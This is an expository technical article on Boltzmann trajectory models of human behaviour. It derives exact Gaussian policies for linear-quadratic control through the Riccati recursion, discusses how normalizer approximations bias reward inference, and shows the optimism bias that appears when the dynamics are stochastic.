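# Exact Boltzmann trajectory models: linear-quadratic and linearly solvable control as models of human behavior

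## What is a Boltzmann trajectory model, and why is it usually hard to compute?

A Boltzmann trajectory model is a probabilistic model of purposeful behavior. It assigns a cost to every course of action a person could take over a whole task, and a probability that falls exponentially as that cost rises. Researchers in robotics, motor neuroscience and machine learning use such models to predict what someone with known aims will do, and to infer someone's aims from what they did. The name comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability that a system at a given temperature is in a state with a given energy.

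The underlying choice rule comes from R. Duncan Luce, who showed in 1959 that if the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, each option's probability is proportional to its own positive weight. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the exponential form for whole paths from the principle of maximum entropy and fitted it to the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

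### The parts of the model

Most of the vocabulary comes from control theory. The state $x_t$ is everything about the situation at time $t$ that affects what happens next, such as the position and velocity of a hand. The control $u_t$ is what the person does at that moment, such as the force their muscles apply. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and a control into the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. We assume throughout this section that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the same state and control always lead to the same next state.

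A trajectory $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and controls over a task of $T$ steps, and its cost adds up along the way:

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t, u_t) + c_T(x_T).$$

Much of the literature uses rewards, which are costs with the sign flipped. A policy $\pi(u \mid x)$ gives the probability of each control in each state. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, the probability of every trajectory under a policy is the product of the probabilities of its controls.

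Two measures of distributions come up constantly. The entropy $H(q) = -\sum_\tau q(\tau)\log q(\tau)$ is zero when one trajectory has all the probability and $\log M$ when $M$ trajectories are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_\tau q(\tau) \log\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)},$$

measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is zero only when the two are equal, and infinite if $q$ gives probability to something that is impossible under $p$.

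The model itself is then one line:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-C(\tau)/\lambda)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(-C(\tau')/\lambda).$$

The normalizer $Z$ is a sum over every trajectory the dynamics allow, or an integral when states and controls are continuous. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still presents the model in this form.

The temperature $\lambda$ has the same units as the cost. Suppose a commuter's cost is travel time, and the two possible routes take 20 and 25 minutes. With $\lambda = 5$ minutes, the odds of taking the faster route are $e^1$ to 1, a probability of 73%. The probability is over 99% with $\lambda = 1$ minute and about 52% with $\lambda = 50$ minutes. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the person always picks a lowest-cost trajectory, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, every trajectory becomes equally likely. Some papers use $\beta = 1/\lambda$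 and call it rationality.

A low temperature alone does not guarantee good behavior, though. Suppose one trajectory has cost 0 and a million others have cost 10, with $\lambda = 1$. Each bad trajectory is about 22,000 times less likely than the good one, but there are so many of them that the person takes the best trajectory only about 2% of the time. A trajectory's probability depends on its cost relative to the costs of all the alternatives, which enter through $Z$.

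Applying the exponential rule to whole trajectories gives different probabilities from applying it to each choice separately. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. The trajectory model gives each route probability one third. Applying the rule at each junction, to the cost of the best continuation, gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the other two. Under this second method, the probabilities change for the return trip, although no route has become better or worse.

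### Where the exponential comes from

The formula is the solution of an optimization problem. Let $p_0$ be a reference distribution over trajectories, describing behavior before the costs come into it. A person may depart from $p_0$ to lower their expected cost, but pays $\lambda$ for each unit of KL divergence. They choose the distribution $q$ that minimizes

$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[C] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0).$$

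To solve this, define a candidate

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\exp(-C(\tau)/\lambda)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\exp(-C/\lambda)].$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $C = -\lambda \log(p^*/p_0) - \lambda \log Z$. Put this into $F$ and the $p_0$ terms cancel:

$$F(q) = \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*) - \lambda \log Z.$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is zero only at $q = p^*$. So the reweighted reference $p^*$ is the unique minimizer, and the minimum is $-\lambda \log Z$, which physicists call the free energy. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, 2025) states the same duality for general probability distributions, including continuous ones.

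If $p_0$ is uniform over $M$ trajectories, then $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \log M - H(q)$, so minimizing $F$ means minimizing expected cost minus $\lambda$ times entropy, which gives the plain formula again. Here $Z$ is an average over trajectories, equal to the earlier sum divided by $M$, which does not depend on the costs.

The derivation does not show that people solve such a problem. One can read it as a theory of a person for whom precision takes effort. Ziebart and colleagues instead treat the exponential form as a cautious modeling choice. Of all the distributions that reproduce the observed average features of the paths, they take the one that adds no further preference among paths.

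### The reference is part of the model

A uniform reference is a substantive assumption, even though it can look neutral. If we multiply $p_0$ by any positive function $g(\tau)$, renormalize, and add $\lambda \log g(\tau)$ to the cost, the predicted behavior stays the same. Suppose the commuter, with $\lambda = 5$ minutes, takes the old road twice as often as a new road of equal length. We can't tell from route frequencies whether the old road has some attraction worth $5 \log 2$ minutes (about 3.5) or the commuter has no preference and habit makes the old road twice as likely under $p_0$.

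In continuous spaces, what counts as "uniform" depends on the coordinates. For example, a distribution that is uniform over an arm's joint angles is not uniform over the hand's positions.

### Why the normalizer is expensive

Ten possible controls at each of 50 steps make $10^{50}$ trajectories, so nobody computes $Z$ by listing them. When the states are few enough to enumerate there is a way round, because trajectories share their endings. Ziebart and colleagues compute $Z$ backward from the end of the task. In the notation used here, the recursion for deterministic dynamics starts from $Z_T(x) = \exp(-c_T(x)/\lambda)$ and repeats

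$$Z_t(x) = \sum_u \exp(-c(x,u)/\lambda)\; Z_{t+1}(f(x,u)).$$

The value at the starting state is the normalizer. The computation now grows with the number of states, controls and steps instead of the number of paths. This was fast enough for a road network of over 300,000 segments, although Ziebart and colleagues also reduced the computation by considering only reasonably good routes.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with deterministic dynamics the normalizer $Z$ is the exponential of the optimal value at the start. In terms of costs, $Z = \exp(-V(x_0)/\lambda)$, where the cost-to-go $V$ is the lowest achievable expected cost, including the entropy term. Computing $Z$ is therefore as hard as solving the planning problem. The state of a seven-joint robot arm has 14 numbers, an angle and a velocity for each joint, so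 a grid with ten values for each number has $10^{14}$ cells.

### Why inference cannot drop it

For prediction with known costs, $Z$ is a single constant, and methods exist for sampling from a distribution without knowing its constant. Inferring costs is harder. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of the cost function. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\theta \mid \tau) \propto P(\theta)\, \frac{\exp(-C_\theta(\tau)/\lambda)}{Z(\theta)},$$

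and $Z$ now takes a different value for every candidate $\theta$.

*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) gives a small example in which the normalizers can be computed exactly. A person shows a robot how to hold a cup, at an angle $s$ between 0 (horizontal) and $\pi/2$ (vertical). The cost is $5(s+1)$ if the person wants the cup horizontal and $\pi/2 - s$ if they want it vertical. The robot initially considers both equally likely. Suppose the person holds the cup at exactly 0, the best possible demonstration of "horizontal". That demonstration costs 5 under the horizontal hypothesis and only 1.57 under the vertical one, because the horizontal cost function takes larger values. With $\lambda = 1$, the robot's belief in "horizontal" is 3% without the normalizers and 95% with them (about 0.0013 for horizontal and 0.79 for vertical).

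A trajectory's cost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the costs of the available alternatives. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) similarly treats a demonstration as evidence for a goal when it earns more reward than trajectories typically earn under that goal, with $Z$ providing the baseline.

One can leave $Z$ out if it is the same for every $\theta$. Hoegerman and Losey show that, for costs that are weighted sums of features with weight vectors of length one, this requires the achievable feature vectors to form a sphere centered at zero. Real tasks rarely meet this condition. For example, the features may be near zero when a person keeps the arm low and level, but large when the person swings it high and tilts it.

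### Sampling and maximum approximations

The obvious remedy is to draw $N$ trajectories uniformly at random and average:

$$Z_{\text{mean}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(-C_\theta(\tau_i)/\lambda).$$

This estimates $Z$ up to a volume factor that is the same for all $\theta$ and cancels. The average is unbiased, but the log-likelihood uses its logarithm, which is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), which studies the same estimate in language-model training, bounds this bias at order $1/N$ when rewards are bounded. The bias is damaging because it differs between candidate values of $\theta$. If good trajectories are rare under some $\theta$, a small sample usually misses them, so $Z_{\text{mean}}$ is too small and that $\theta$ looks more likely than it is.

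Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, show that if only the KL divergence between the target distribution and the sampling distribution is known, the number of samples $N$ needed for a given relative accuracy grows exponentially in that divergence, and no estimator does better in the worst case. The divergence tends to grow with the number of steps in a task. At one unit per step, 50 steps multiply the number of samples needed by $e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Sampling from a distribution closer to the target helps a great deal and is still current practice. For example, *rePIRL* (2026), a method for learning rewards for language-model reasoning, trains a policy alongside the reward, samples from that policy and reweights the samples.

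The other shortcut replaces the whole integral by its largest term:

$$Z_{\text{max}}(\theta) = \max_\tau \exp(-C_\theta(\tau)/\lambda).$$

This approximation needs one optimization per candidate and scores a demonstration by how much worse it is than the best trajectory. In the cup example, it puts the belief in "horizontal" at 83%, far better than 3% but short of 95%. The belief is too low because $Z_{\text{max}}$ doesn't count the trajectories that are nearly as good as the best. If there are many, the true $Z$ is large and any single demonstration is weak evidence, so the approximation favors flat cost functions over steep ones. Small samples usually have the opposite bias.

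Hoegerman and Losey argue that the error of $Z_{\text{max}}$ vanishes as the person becomes perfectly rational. Their proof replaces the integral by a finite set of trajectories, and in a continuous space the result needs a qualification. In the cup example the steep cost function is five times steeper, and a factor of five in the odds survives at any low temperature. For most demonstrations the exponential terms swamp it. But at an angle of $\pi/12$, where the demonstration is equally far from optimal under both hypotheses, the maximum gives a belief of one half, and the exact answer approaches five sixths. (The Laplace approximation restores the missing width.)

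The experiments fit this account reasonably well. With ten samples in the cup example, sampling was more accurate when people were noisy, and using the maximum was more accurate when they were consistent. In each of three simulated robot tasks, with 100 simulated people per task, ignoring $Z$ gave the worst estimates. The best came from Double Metropolis–Hastings, which generates an artificial trajectory for each candidate $\theta$ so that the normalizers cancel. It also had the lowest error when ten real users corrected a robot arm, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. The method still has to simulate trajectories from the model.

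### A case with an exact answer

Sometimes the integral has a closed form. Suppose a person is a distance $d$ from a target and makes a single movement $u$, paying for the miss and for the effort:

$$C(u) = \tfrac{1}{2} q (d-u)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} r u^2.$$

Completing the square gives

$$C(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}(q+r)(u-u^*)^2 + C^*, \qquad u^* = \frac{q\,d}{q+r}, \qquad C^* = \frac{q\,r\,d^2}{2(q+r)}.$$

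As a function of $u$, $\exp(-C/\lambda)$ is a Gaussian bell curve, whose area is a textbook integral:

$$Z = \exp(-C^*/\lambda)\,\sqrt{\frac{2\pi\lambda}{q+r}}.$$

The movement therefore follows a Gaussian with mean $u^*$ and variance $\lambda/(q+r)$. With $d = 10$, $q = 4$, $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the person moves 8 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1. They undershoot because the model penalizes effort, and their movements vary less when $q$ or $r$ is larger. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a whole trajectory of many steps is also Gaussian.

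The formula also shows how the shortcuts go wrong. Suppose we want to estimate $q$ and $r$ from many observed movements, with $\lambda$ known. Without $Z$, $q = r = 0$ fits any data best, because every movement then has zero cost. $Z_{\text{max}}$ keeps the factor $\exp(-C^*/\lambda)$ but drops the square root, so the fit still improves as $q + r$ shrinks toward zero, as long as the movements vary at all. The exact normalizer contributes a factor $\sqrt{q+r}$ to the likelihood of each movement. This factor favors larger values of $q + r$, and the fit is best when $\lambda/(q+r)$ equals the observed variance.

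## Why does the model become a Gaussian when dynamics are linear and costs are quadratic?

A single movement toward a target followed a Gaussian because its cost was a quadratic function of the movement. The same is true of longer tasks when the dynamics are linear, because every later state is a weighted sum of the starting state and the controls so far. A quadratic cost on the states is therefore also quadratic in the controls, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian in any number of dimensions. The argument fails for nonlinear dynamics because if the next state contained $u^2$, for example, a squared state cost would contain $u^4$.

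Let the state be a vector of $n$ numbers and the control a vector of $m$ numbers, with

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad C = \tfrac12 \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\right) + \tfrac12 x_T^\top Q_T x_T.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes on its own, and $B$ describes how the control changes it. $Q$ and $Q_T$ penalize distance from the target, which is zero, and $R$ penalizes effort. Control engineers call minimizing this cost the linear-quadratic regulator problem. We assume for now that $R$ is positive definite, meaning that $u^\top R u > 0$ for every nonzero $u$, and that the state costs are never negative.

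### Stacking the controls

Two steps are enough to see the pattern. The dynamics give $x_1 = Ax_0 + Bu_0$ and $x_2 = A^2x_0 + ABu_0 + Bu_1$. For any number of steps, Lall, in *Linear quadratic regulator*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, collects all the states into one long vector $\mathbf{x}$ and all the controls into another, $\mathbf{u}$. In slightly different notation,

$$\mathbf{x} = G\mathbf{u} + F x_0,$$

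where $G$ and $F$ contain only products of $A$ and $B$. Let $\bar Q$ and $\bar R$ be the large block-diagonal matrices that hold the costs for each time step. Substituting for the states gives

$$C = \tfrac12 \mathbf{u}^\top H \mathbf{u} + h^\top \mathbf{u} + c, \qquad H = \bar R + G^\top \bar Q G, \qquad h = G^\top \bar Q F x_0,$$

with a constant $c = \tfrac12 x_0^\top F^\top \bar Q F x_0$. Completing the square turns this into

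$$C = \tfrac12 (\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}^*)^\top H (\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}^*) + C^*, \qquad \mathbf{u}^* = -H^{-1}h, \qquad C^* = c - \tfrac12 h^\top H^{-1} h.$$

So $\exp(-C/\lambda)$ is proportional to a Gaussian density with mean $-H^{-1}h$ and covariance $\lambda H^{-1}$, and the standard Gaussian integral gives the normalizer:

$$Z = \exp(-C^*/\lambda)\,\frac{(2\pi\lambda)^{mT/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}}.$$

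With one control and one step, $H$ is the number $q + r$, and this gives the earlier formula. The states are a linear function of the controls, so they are Gaussian too.

Because the integral is over controls, the reference distribution is uniform over controls. No proper uniform distribution exists on an infinite range, but a constant density works as long as $Z$ is finite. A linear change of coordinates, such as measuring force in pounds instead of newtons, multiplies $Z$ by a constant and doesn't change the predicted behavior.

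Now take the smallest example with more than one step. A person starts one unit from the target and makes two movements, with $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ and cost $\tfrac12(u_0^2 + u_1^2 + x_2^2)$. Since $x_2 = 1 + u_0 + u_1$, we get

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \tfrac12, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

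Both movements have mean $-1/3$, so on average the person covers a third of the distance with each movement and stops a third short. The minimum cost is $C^* = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac16$. Each movement has variance $2\lambda/3$, and the covariance of $u_0$ and $u_1$ is $-\lambda/3$. The determinant of $H$ is 3, so $Z = e^{-1/(6\lambda)}\, 2\pi\lambda/\sqrt3$.

Because the covariance is negative, the second movement tends to be shorter when the first is too long. The variance of the final position is therefore $2\lambda/3$, half the $4\lambda/3$ that independent movements with the same variances would give.

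### Working backward

The stacked formula treats the task as one big draw of all the controls. It's less obvious from $H$ what the person does on finding themselves in a particular state halfway through. For that we can use the backward recursion for $Z_t(x)$, with an integral over controls in place of the sum:

$$Z_t(x) = \int \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^\top Q x + u^\top R u}{2\lambda}\right) Z_{t+1}(Ax + Bu)\, du.$$

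Write $Z_t(x) = \exp(-V_t(x)/\lambda)$, where $V_t$ is the cost-to-go, and suppose that $V_{t+1}(x) = \tfrac12 x^\top P_{t+1} x + k_{t+1}$ for some matrix $P_{t+1}$ and constant $k_{t+1}$. This holds at the end of the task, with $P_T = Q_T$ and $k_T = 0$. The cost of choosing $u$ in state $x$ and then continuing is

$$\tfrac12 x^\top Q x + \tfrac12 u^\top R u + \tfrac12 (Ax+Bu)^\top P_{t+1}(Ax+Bu) + k_{t+1}.$$

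Completing the square in $u$ gives

$$\tfrac12 (u + K_t x)^\top M_t (u + K_t x) + \tfrac12 x^\top P_t x + k_{t+1},$$

with

$$M_t = R + B^\top P_{t+1} B, \qquad K_t = M_t^{-1} B^\top P_{t+1} A,$$

$$P_t = Q + A^\top P_{t+1} A - A^\top P_{t+1} B\, M_t^{-1} B^\top P_{t+1} A.$$

The equation for $P_t$ is the Riccati recursion. Integrating over $u$ removes the first square and leaves a constant behind, so $V_t$ is again a quadratic plus a constant, with

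$$k_t = k_{t+1} - \lambda \log\sqrt{(2\pi\lambda)^m / \det M_t}.$$

The argument therefore repeats all the way back to the start. Dividing the integrand by the integral gives the probability of each control in each state:

$$\pi_t(u \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(-K_t x,\; \lambda M_t^{-1}\right).$$

The gain $K_t$ is how strongly the person responds to the current state. $M_t$ is how steeply the total cost (present effort plus all later costs) rises as the control moves away from its best value.

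In the two-movement example all the matrices are single numbers, and the recursion simplifies to $P_t = P_{t+1}/(1 + P_{t+1})$. We start with $P_2 = 1$ and work upward from the second movement to the first:

| Movement | $P_{t+1}$ | $M_t$ | Gain $K_t$ | Policy variance | $P_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ($t=0$) | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3 | $2\lambda/3$ | 1/3 |
| Second ($t=1$) | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | $\lambda/2$ | 1/2 |

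On average, the person first moves a third of the way to the target and then half the remaining distance. With $\lambda = 0.06$, the first movement has a standard deviation of 0.2. If it falls short by that amount, the person is 0.867 from the target instead of 0.667, and the second movement averages 0.433 instead of 0.333. The extra 0.1 makes up half the shortfall.

*Maximum Entropy Optimal Density Control of Discrete-time Linear Systems and Schrödinger Bridges* (Ito and Kashima, 2022) states this policy as Proposition 1, for costs on effort and the final state, and proves it with the same backward integration. *Maximum Entropy Density Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Quadratic Cost* (Ito and Kashima, 2023) adds running costs on the state and on products of state and control, and gives a shorter proof that completes the square in the whole objective. The proof shows that any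 policy's expected cost minus $\lambda$ times its entropy exceeds the minimum by exactly $\lambda$ times its expected KL divergence from the Gaussian policy, summed over the steps, so the Gaussian is the unique optimum. The proof allows policies that depend on the entire history of states and controls, but the optimal policy uses only the current state.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) had already published this form in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They extended the maximum entropy argument for paths to a person who cannot see future states before acting. They maximized causal entropy, the sum of the uncertainties of each action given only what the person has seen so far, and derived the backward recursion and its closed form for linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. (Their printed recursion omits $R$ from one block, although the formula for the action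 values includes it.) With deterministic dynamics and a known start, the entropy of the trajectory equals the sum of the action entropies along it, so their maximum causal entropy policy and the Boltzmann trajectory model are the same.

The maximum-entropy derivation gives another reason to expect a Gaussian. In the quadratic case, the policy has to match the observed averages of products such as $x_t x_t^\top$, and the maximum-entropy distribution with fixed averages of that kind is a Gaussian.

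Moving the target away from zero adds an offset to the mean control and leaves its spread unchanged. *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation* (Monfort, Liu and Ziebart, 2015) models hand movements with a ten-number state: three positions, three velocities, three accelerations and a constant 1. The constant lets a quadratic form include linear terms, so the target can be anywhere.

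In long tasks the recursion often converges. If we add a running cost of $\tfrac12 x_t^2$ to the example, $P$ takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615 going backward from the end, and approaches the golden ratio, 1.618. Far from the end, the person corrects about 62% of their distance from the target at each step, with variance $0.38\lambda$. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves that a fixed linear-Gaussian policy of this kind is optimal when the task never ends and later costs count for less. The proof requires a positive definite $R$ and conditions that guarantee a stabilizing solution of the Riccati equation. The paper omits the factor of one half from its costs, so its variance has $\lambda/2$ where ours has $\lambda$. *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR* (2025) uses the same convention. Mixing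 the two conventions makes temperatures wrong by a factor of two.

### Why the two derivations agree

Each step of the policy has density $\exp\{-[c(x_t,u_t) + V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) - V_t(x_t)]/\lambda\}$. When we multiply these over a whole trajectory, every intermediate $V$ appears once with each sign and cancels. What remains is

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_t(u_t \mid x_t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{C(\tau) - V_0(x_0)}{\lambda}\right) = \frac{\exp(-C(\tau)/\lambda)}{Z},$$

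which is the stacked Gaussian. The cancellation works because the next state is certain once the person has chosen a control, so the $V_{t+1}$ in one factor is evaluated at the state that the next factor starts from. Random dynamics spoil it.

We can check this by hand in the example. The second movement is $-x_1/2$ plus independent noise of variance $\lambda/2$, where $x_1 = 1 + u_0$. The second movement therefore has mean $-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 = -\tfrac13$, overall variance $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{2\lambda}{3} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} = \tfrac{2\lambda}{3}$, and covariance $-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{2\lambda}{3} = -\tfrac{\lambda}{3}$ with $u_0$, all of which match the stacked values. The minimum cost also matches, since $\tfrac12 P_0 x_0^2 = \tfrac16$, and the product of the $M_t$ is $\tfrac32 \cdot 2 = 3$, which is the determinant of $H$.

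The last equality, $\det H = \prod_t \det M_t$, holds in general because the Riccati recursion eliminates the controls from the stacked problem one at a time, starting with the last. Frison, in *An N2 and n2x Condensing Method for LQ Control Problem*, shows this for two steps by reversing the order of the rows and columns of $H$ and applying a Cholesky factorization, the standard way to split a positive definite matrix into triangular factors. In our example, the first pivot is 2, which is $M_1$. Eliminating the second movement changes the remaining entry from 2 to $2 - 1\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 1 = \tfrac32$, which is $M_0$. Skaf, in *Solving the LQR Problem by Block Elimination*, similarly derives the recursion from the equations for the best controls. The optimal control solvers *Cyqlone* (2025) and *DAOCP* (2026) still rely on this connection, using factorizations that produce the cost-to-go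 matrices as intermediate results.

Choosing between the stacked problem and the recursion is mostly a matter of convenience and speed. According to Lall, solving the stacked problem naively takes time proportional to $T^3$, while the recursion takes time proportional to $T$. A less naive treatment of the stacked problem can match the recursion's scaling, and *An alternative use of the Riccati recursion for efficient optimization* reduces the growth to $T^2$ while keeping the dense matrix $H$. Either method takes far less computation than general planning. A linear-quadratic problem with 14 state variables needs only a symmetric 14-by-14 matrix, with 105 distinct entries, to describe how the cost-to-go depends on the state, compared with the $10^{14}$ grid cells of the seven-joint arm.

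### When the Gaussian exists

Both derivations divide by a curvature that must be positive in every direction. This holds exactly when $M_t = R + B^\top P_{t+1}B$ is positive definite at every step or, equivalently, when $H$ is positive definite, because the $M_t$ are the pivots of $H$. Our assumptions about $Q$, $Q_T$ and $R$ guarantee this, but they are stronger than necessary.

Suppose two opposing muscles move a joint, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + u^{(1)} - u^{(2)}$, and effort is free. Tensing both muscles equally affects neither the movement nor the cost, so $H$ is flat in that direction, $\exp(-C/\lambda)$ doesn't decay along it, and $Z$ is infinite. An ordinary optimal controller can still choose any of the equally good solutions, but a Boltzmann model would have to spread probability evenly over an infinite line, which is impossible. Adding any positive cost on effort makes $Z$ finite.

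If $H$ has a direction of negative curvature, the cost falls without limit and no optimal controller exists either. A negative state cost can still give a valid model if the cost of effort outweighs it. For example, the cost $\tfrac12 u^2 + \tfrac12 q(x+u)^2$ with $q = -\tfrac12$ describes a single movement by someone who wants to get away from zero. Here $M = \tfrac12$, and the person doubles their distance from zero on average, with variance $2\lambda$. At $q = -1$, $M = 0$ and the model breaks down. Ito and Kashima (2022) give a less artificial example, a 50-step problem whose final-state weight has eigenvalues of $-45.81$ and $3.33$. Their problem needs the negative weight to produce a prescribed spread of final states, and the condition on $M_t$ still holds.

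### What the Gaussian form commits one to

The temperature $\lambda$ doesn't appear in the equations for $P_t$ and $K_t$, so a person's average behavior is the same as the ordinary optimal controller's, however noisy they are. This is a special property of quadratic costs. Suppose a cyclist's cost rises by three units for each centimeter of drift toward a ditch and by one unit for each centimeter toward the middle of the road. Under the Boltzmann rule, their average position shifts $2\lambda/3$ centimeters away from the ditch, so a noisier cyclist keeps a wider margin. A quadratic cost is symmetric about its minimum, so noise can't produce such a margin. If people systematically stop short of a target, the only explanations available in the linear-quadratic model are the cost of effort and where they want to go.

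For the same reason, average movements give no information about $\lambda$. The spread of the movements gives some, but only relative to the costs, because multiplying $Q$, $R$, $Q_T$ and $\lambda$ by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. This is why both papers by Ito and Kashima can set the temperature to one without losing generality.

The spread of the controls, $\lambda M_t^{-1}$, depends on neither the state nor the control. Someone reaching 30 centimeters should therefore show the same scatter as someone reaching 10, given the same time and costs. This conflicts with signal-dependent noise, in which larger commands are more variable, and how well human movements fit the prediction is an empirical question. The model also predicts that once we subtract $-K_t x_t$ from each control, the remaining deviations are independent from one step to the next. The controls themselves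 are correlated, as in the example, but only because the person reacts to the consequences of earlier deviations.

Variability depends on the stage of the task and on direction, and is smaller where a deviation would add more to the total cost. In the two-movement example, raising the weight on the final position from 1 to 100 reduces the variance of the second movement from $0.5\lambda$ to about $0.01\lambda$, because the person cannot correct an error in it. The variance of the first movement falls only from $0.67\lambda$ to $0.50\lambda$, because the second movement can still correct an error in the first. Direction matters in the same way. If someone makes one movement in a plane, with an effort weight of 1, a weight of 99 on ending at the right height and no weight on horizontal position, their horizontal standard deviation is ten times the vertical one.

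Since $M_t$ determines both the spread and the gain, the two are tied together. When the state is one number and $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, a line of algebra gives

$$\text{variance of } u_t \text{ given } x_t = \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(1 - K_t).$$

The example satisfies this relation, with gains of 1/3 and 1/2 and variances of $2\lambda/3$ and $\lambda/2$. So within a task, a person should vary least when they correct most strongly. This prediction does not follow from a model with freely chosen noise. Anyone who fits gains and variances separately should check that the relation holds before interpreting them as one Boltzmann policy.

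The temperature $\lambda$ also determines how far the average cost exceeds the minimum. A trajectory's excess cost is $\tfrac12(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}^*)^\top H(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}^*)$, which averages $\lambda/2$ for each control variable at each step, or $mT\lambda/2$ in total. This average does not depend on the dynamics or the cost weights. In the example, the average cost is $\tfrac16 + \lambda$. For a person with two control variables and 50 steps, the average cost is $50\lambda$ above the minimum.

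Finally, a Gaussian has only one peak. If a person can walk around a table on either side, a Boltzmann model with a suitable cost gives probability to both routes, while a single Gaussian fitted to the same walks peaks in the middle of the table. Mixing several Gaussian models can avoid this problem. Monfort and colleagues compute a separate policy for each combination of target, intention and duration, and use Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each combination as the hand moves. Their prediction can then have several peaks, and each component still needs only one matrix update per time step.

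Another approach is to apply the formulas locally. Lall describes a procedure that linearizes nonlinear dynamics around a guessed trajectory, solves the resulting linear-quadratic problem, updates the guess and repeats. He notes that it only sometimes converges, and only sometimes to the global optimum. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) uses a related procedure to obtain Gaussian policies for nonlinear tasks. The result is an approximation around one way of doing the task. If the initial guess took the walker to the left of the table, the resulting Gaussian would also be on the left.

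## What changes when the dynamics themselves are random?

So far, a person who chose a control knew exactly which state would follow. Real tasks are rarely like that, because a gust of wind can push a cyclist sideways whatever they do with the handlebars. In a linear system we can write

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, W).$$

The process noise $w_t$ has covariance $W$ and is independent from one step to the next. The person can't control it. (We leave aside noise that enters through the control itself.)

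The obvious way to extend the Boltzmann model is to multiply each trajectory's probability under the dynamics by the exponential of its cost:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)\right]\exp(-C(\tau)/\lambda).$$

This is again the reweighted reference distribution $p^*$, whose reference now combines uniform controls with the true dynamics. Unfortunately, the exponential reweights the noise as well as the controls.

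### Luck as something one can choose

Suppose the commuter from earlier, with $\lambda = 5$ minutes, can take a main road in 30 minutes or a shortcut over a lift bridge. The shortcut takes 20 minutes if the bridge is down and 80 if it is up. Both are equally likely, and the commuter can't find out in advance. The main road has weight $e^{-30/5} \approx 0.0025$. The shortcut has weight $\tfrac12 e^{-20/5} + \tfrac12 e^{-80/5} \approx 0.0092$, nearly all of it from trips when the bridge is down. So the model predicts that the commuter takes the shortcut 79% of the time, although the shortcut takes 50 minutes on average. It also implies that the bridge is down on over 99.99% of the days when they take the shortcut.

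Making the bad outcome worse barely changes the prediction. If a raised bridge meant waiting a week, the shortcut would still count as a route of $20 + 5\log 2 \approx 23.5$ minutes.

The backward recursion shows the same thing in general. It now averages $Z_{t+1}$ over the noise, so in terms of the cost-to-go $V = -\lambda \log Z$, the score of a control is

$$c(x,u) - \lambda \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(-V_{t+1}(x')/\lambda)\right].$$

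A risk-neutral planner would use $\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(x')]$ for the second term. The expression here is never larger than that average, and when $V_{t+1}$ varies little it is approximately $\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] - \mathrm{Var}[V_{t+1}]/(2\lambda)$. Lower $V$ is better, so uncertainty about the outcome makes a control look more attractive. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives this recursion in terms of rewards and calls it optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate the result even if other likely outcomes are terrible.

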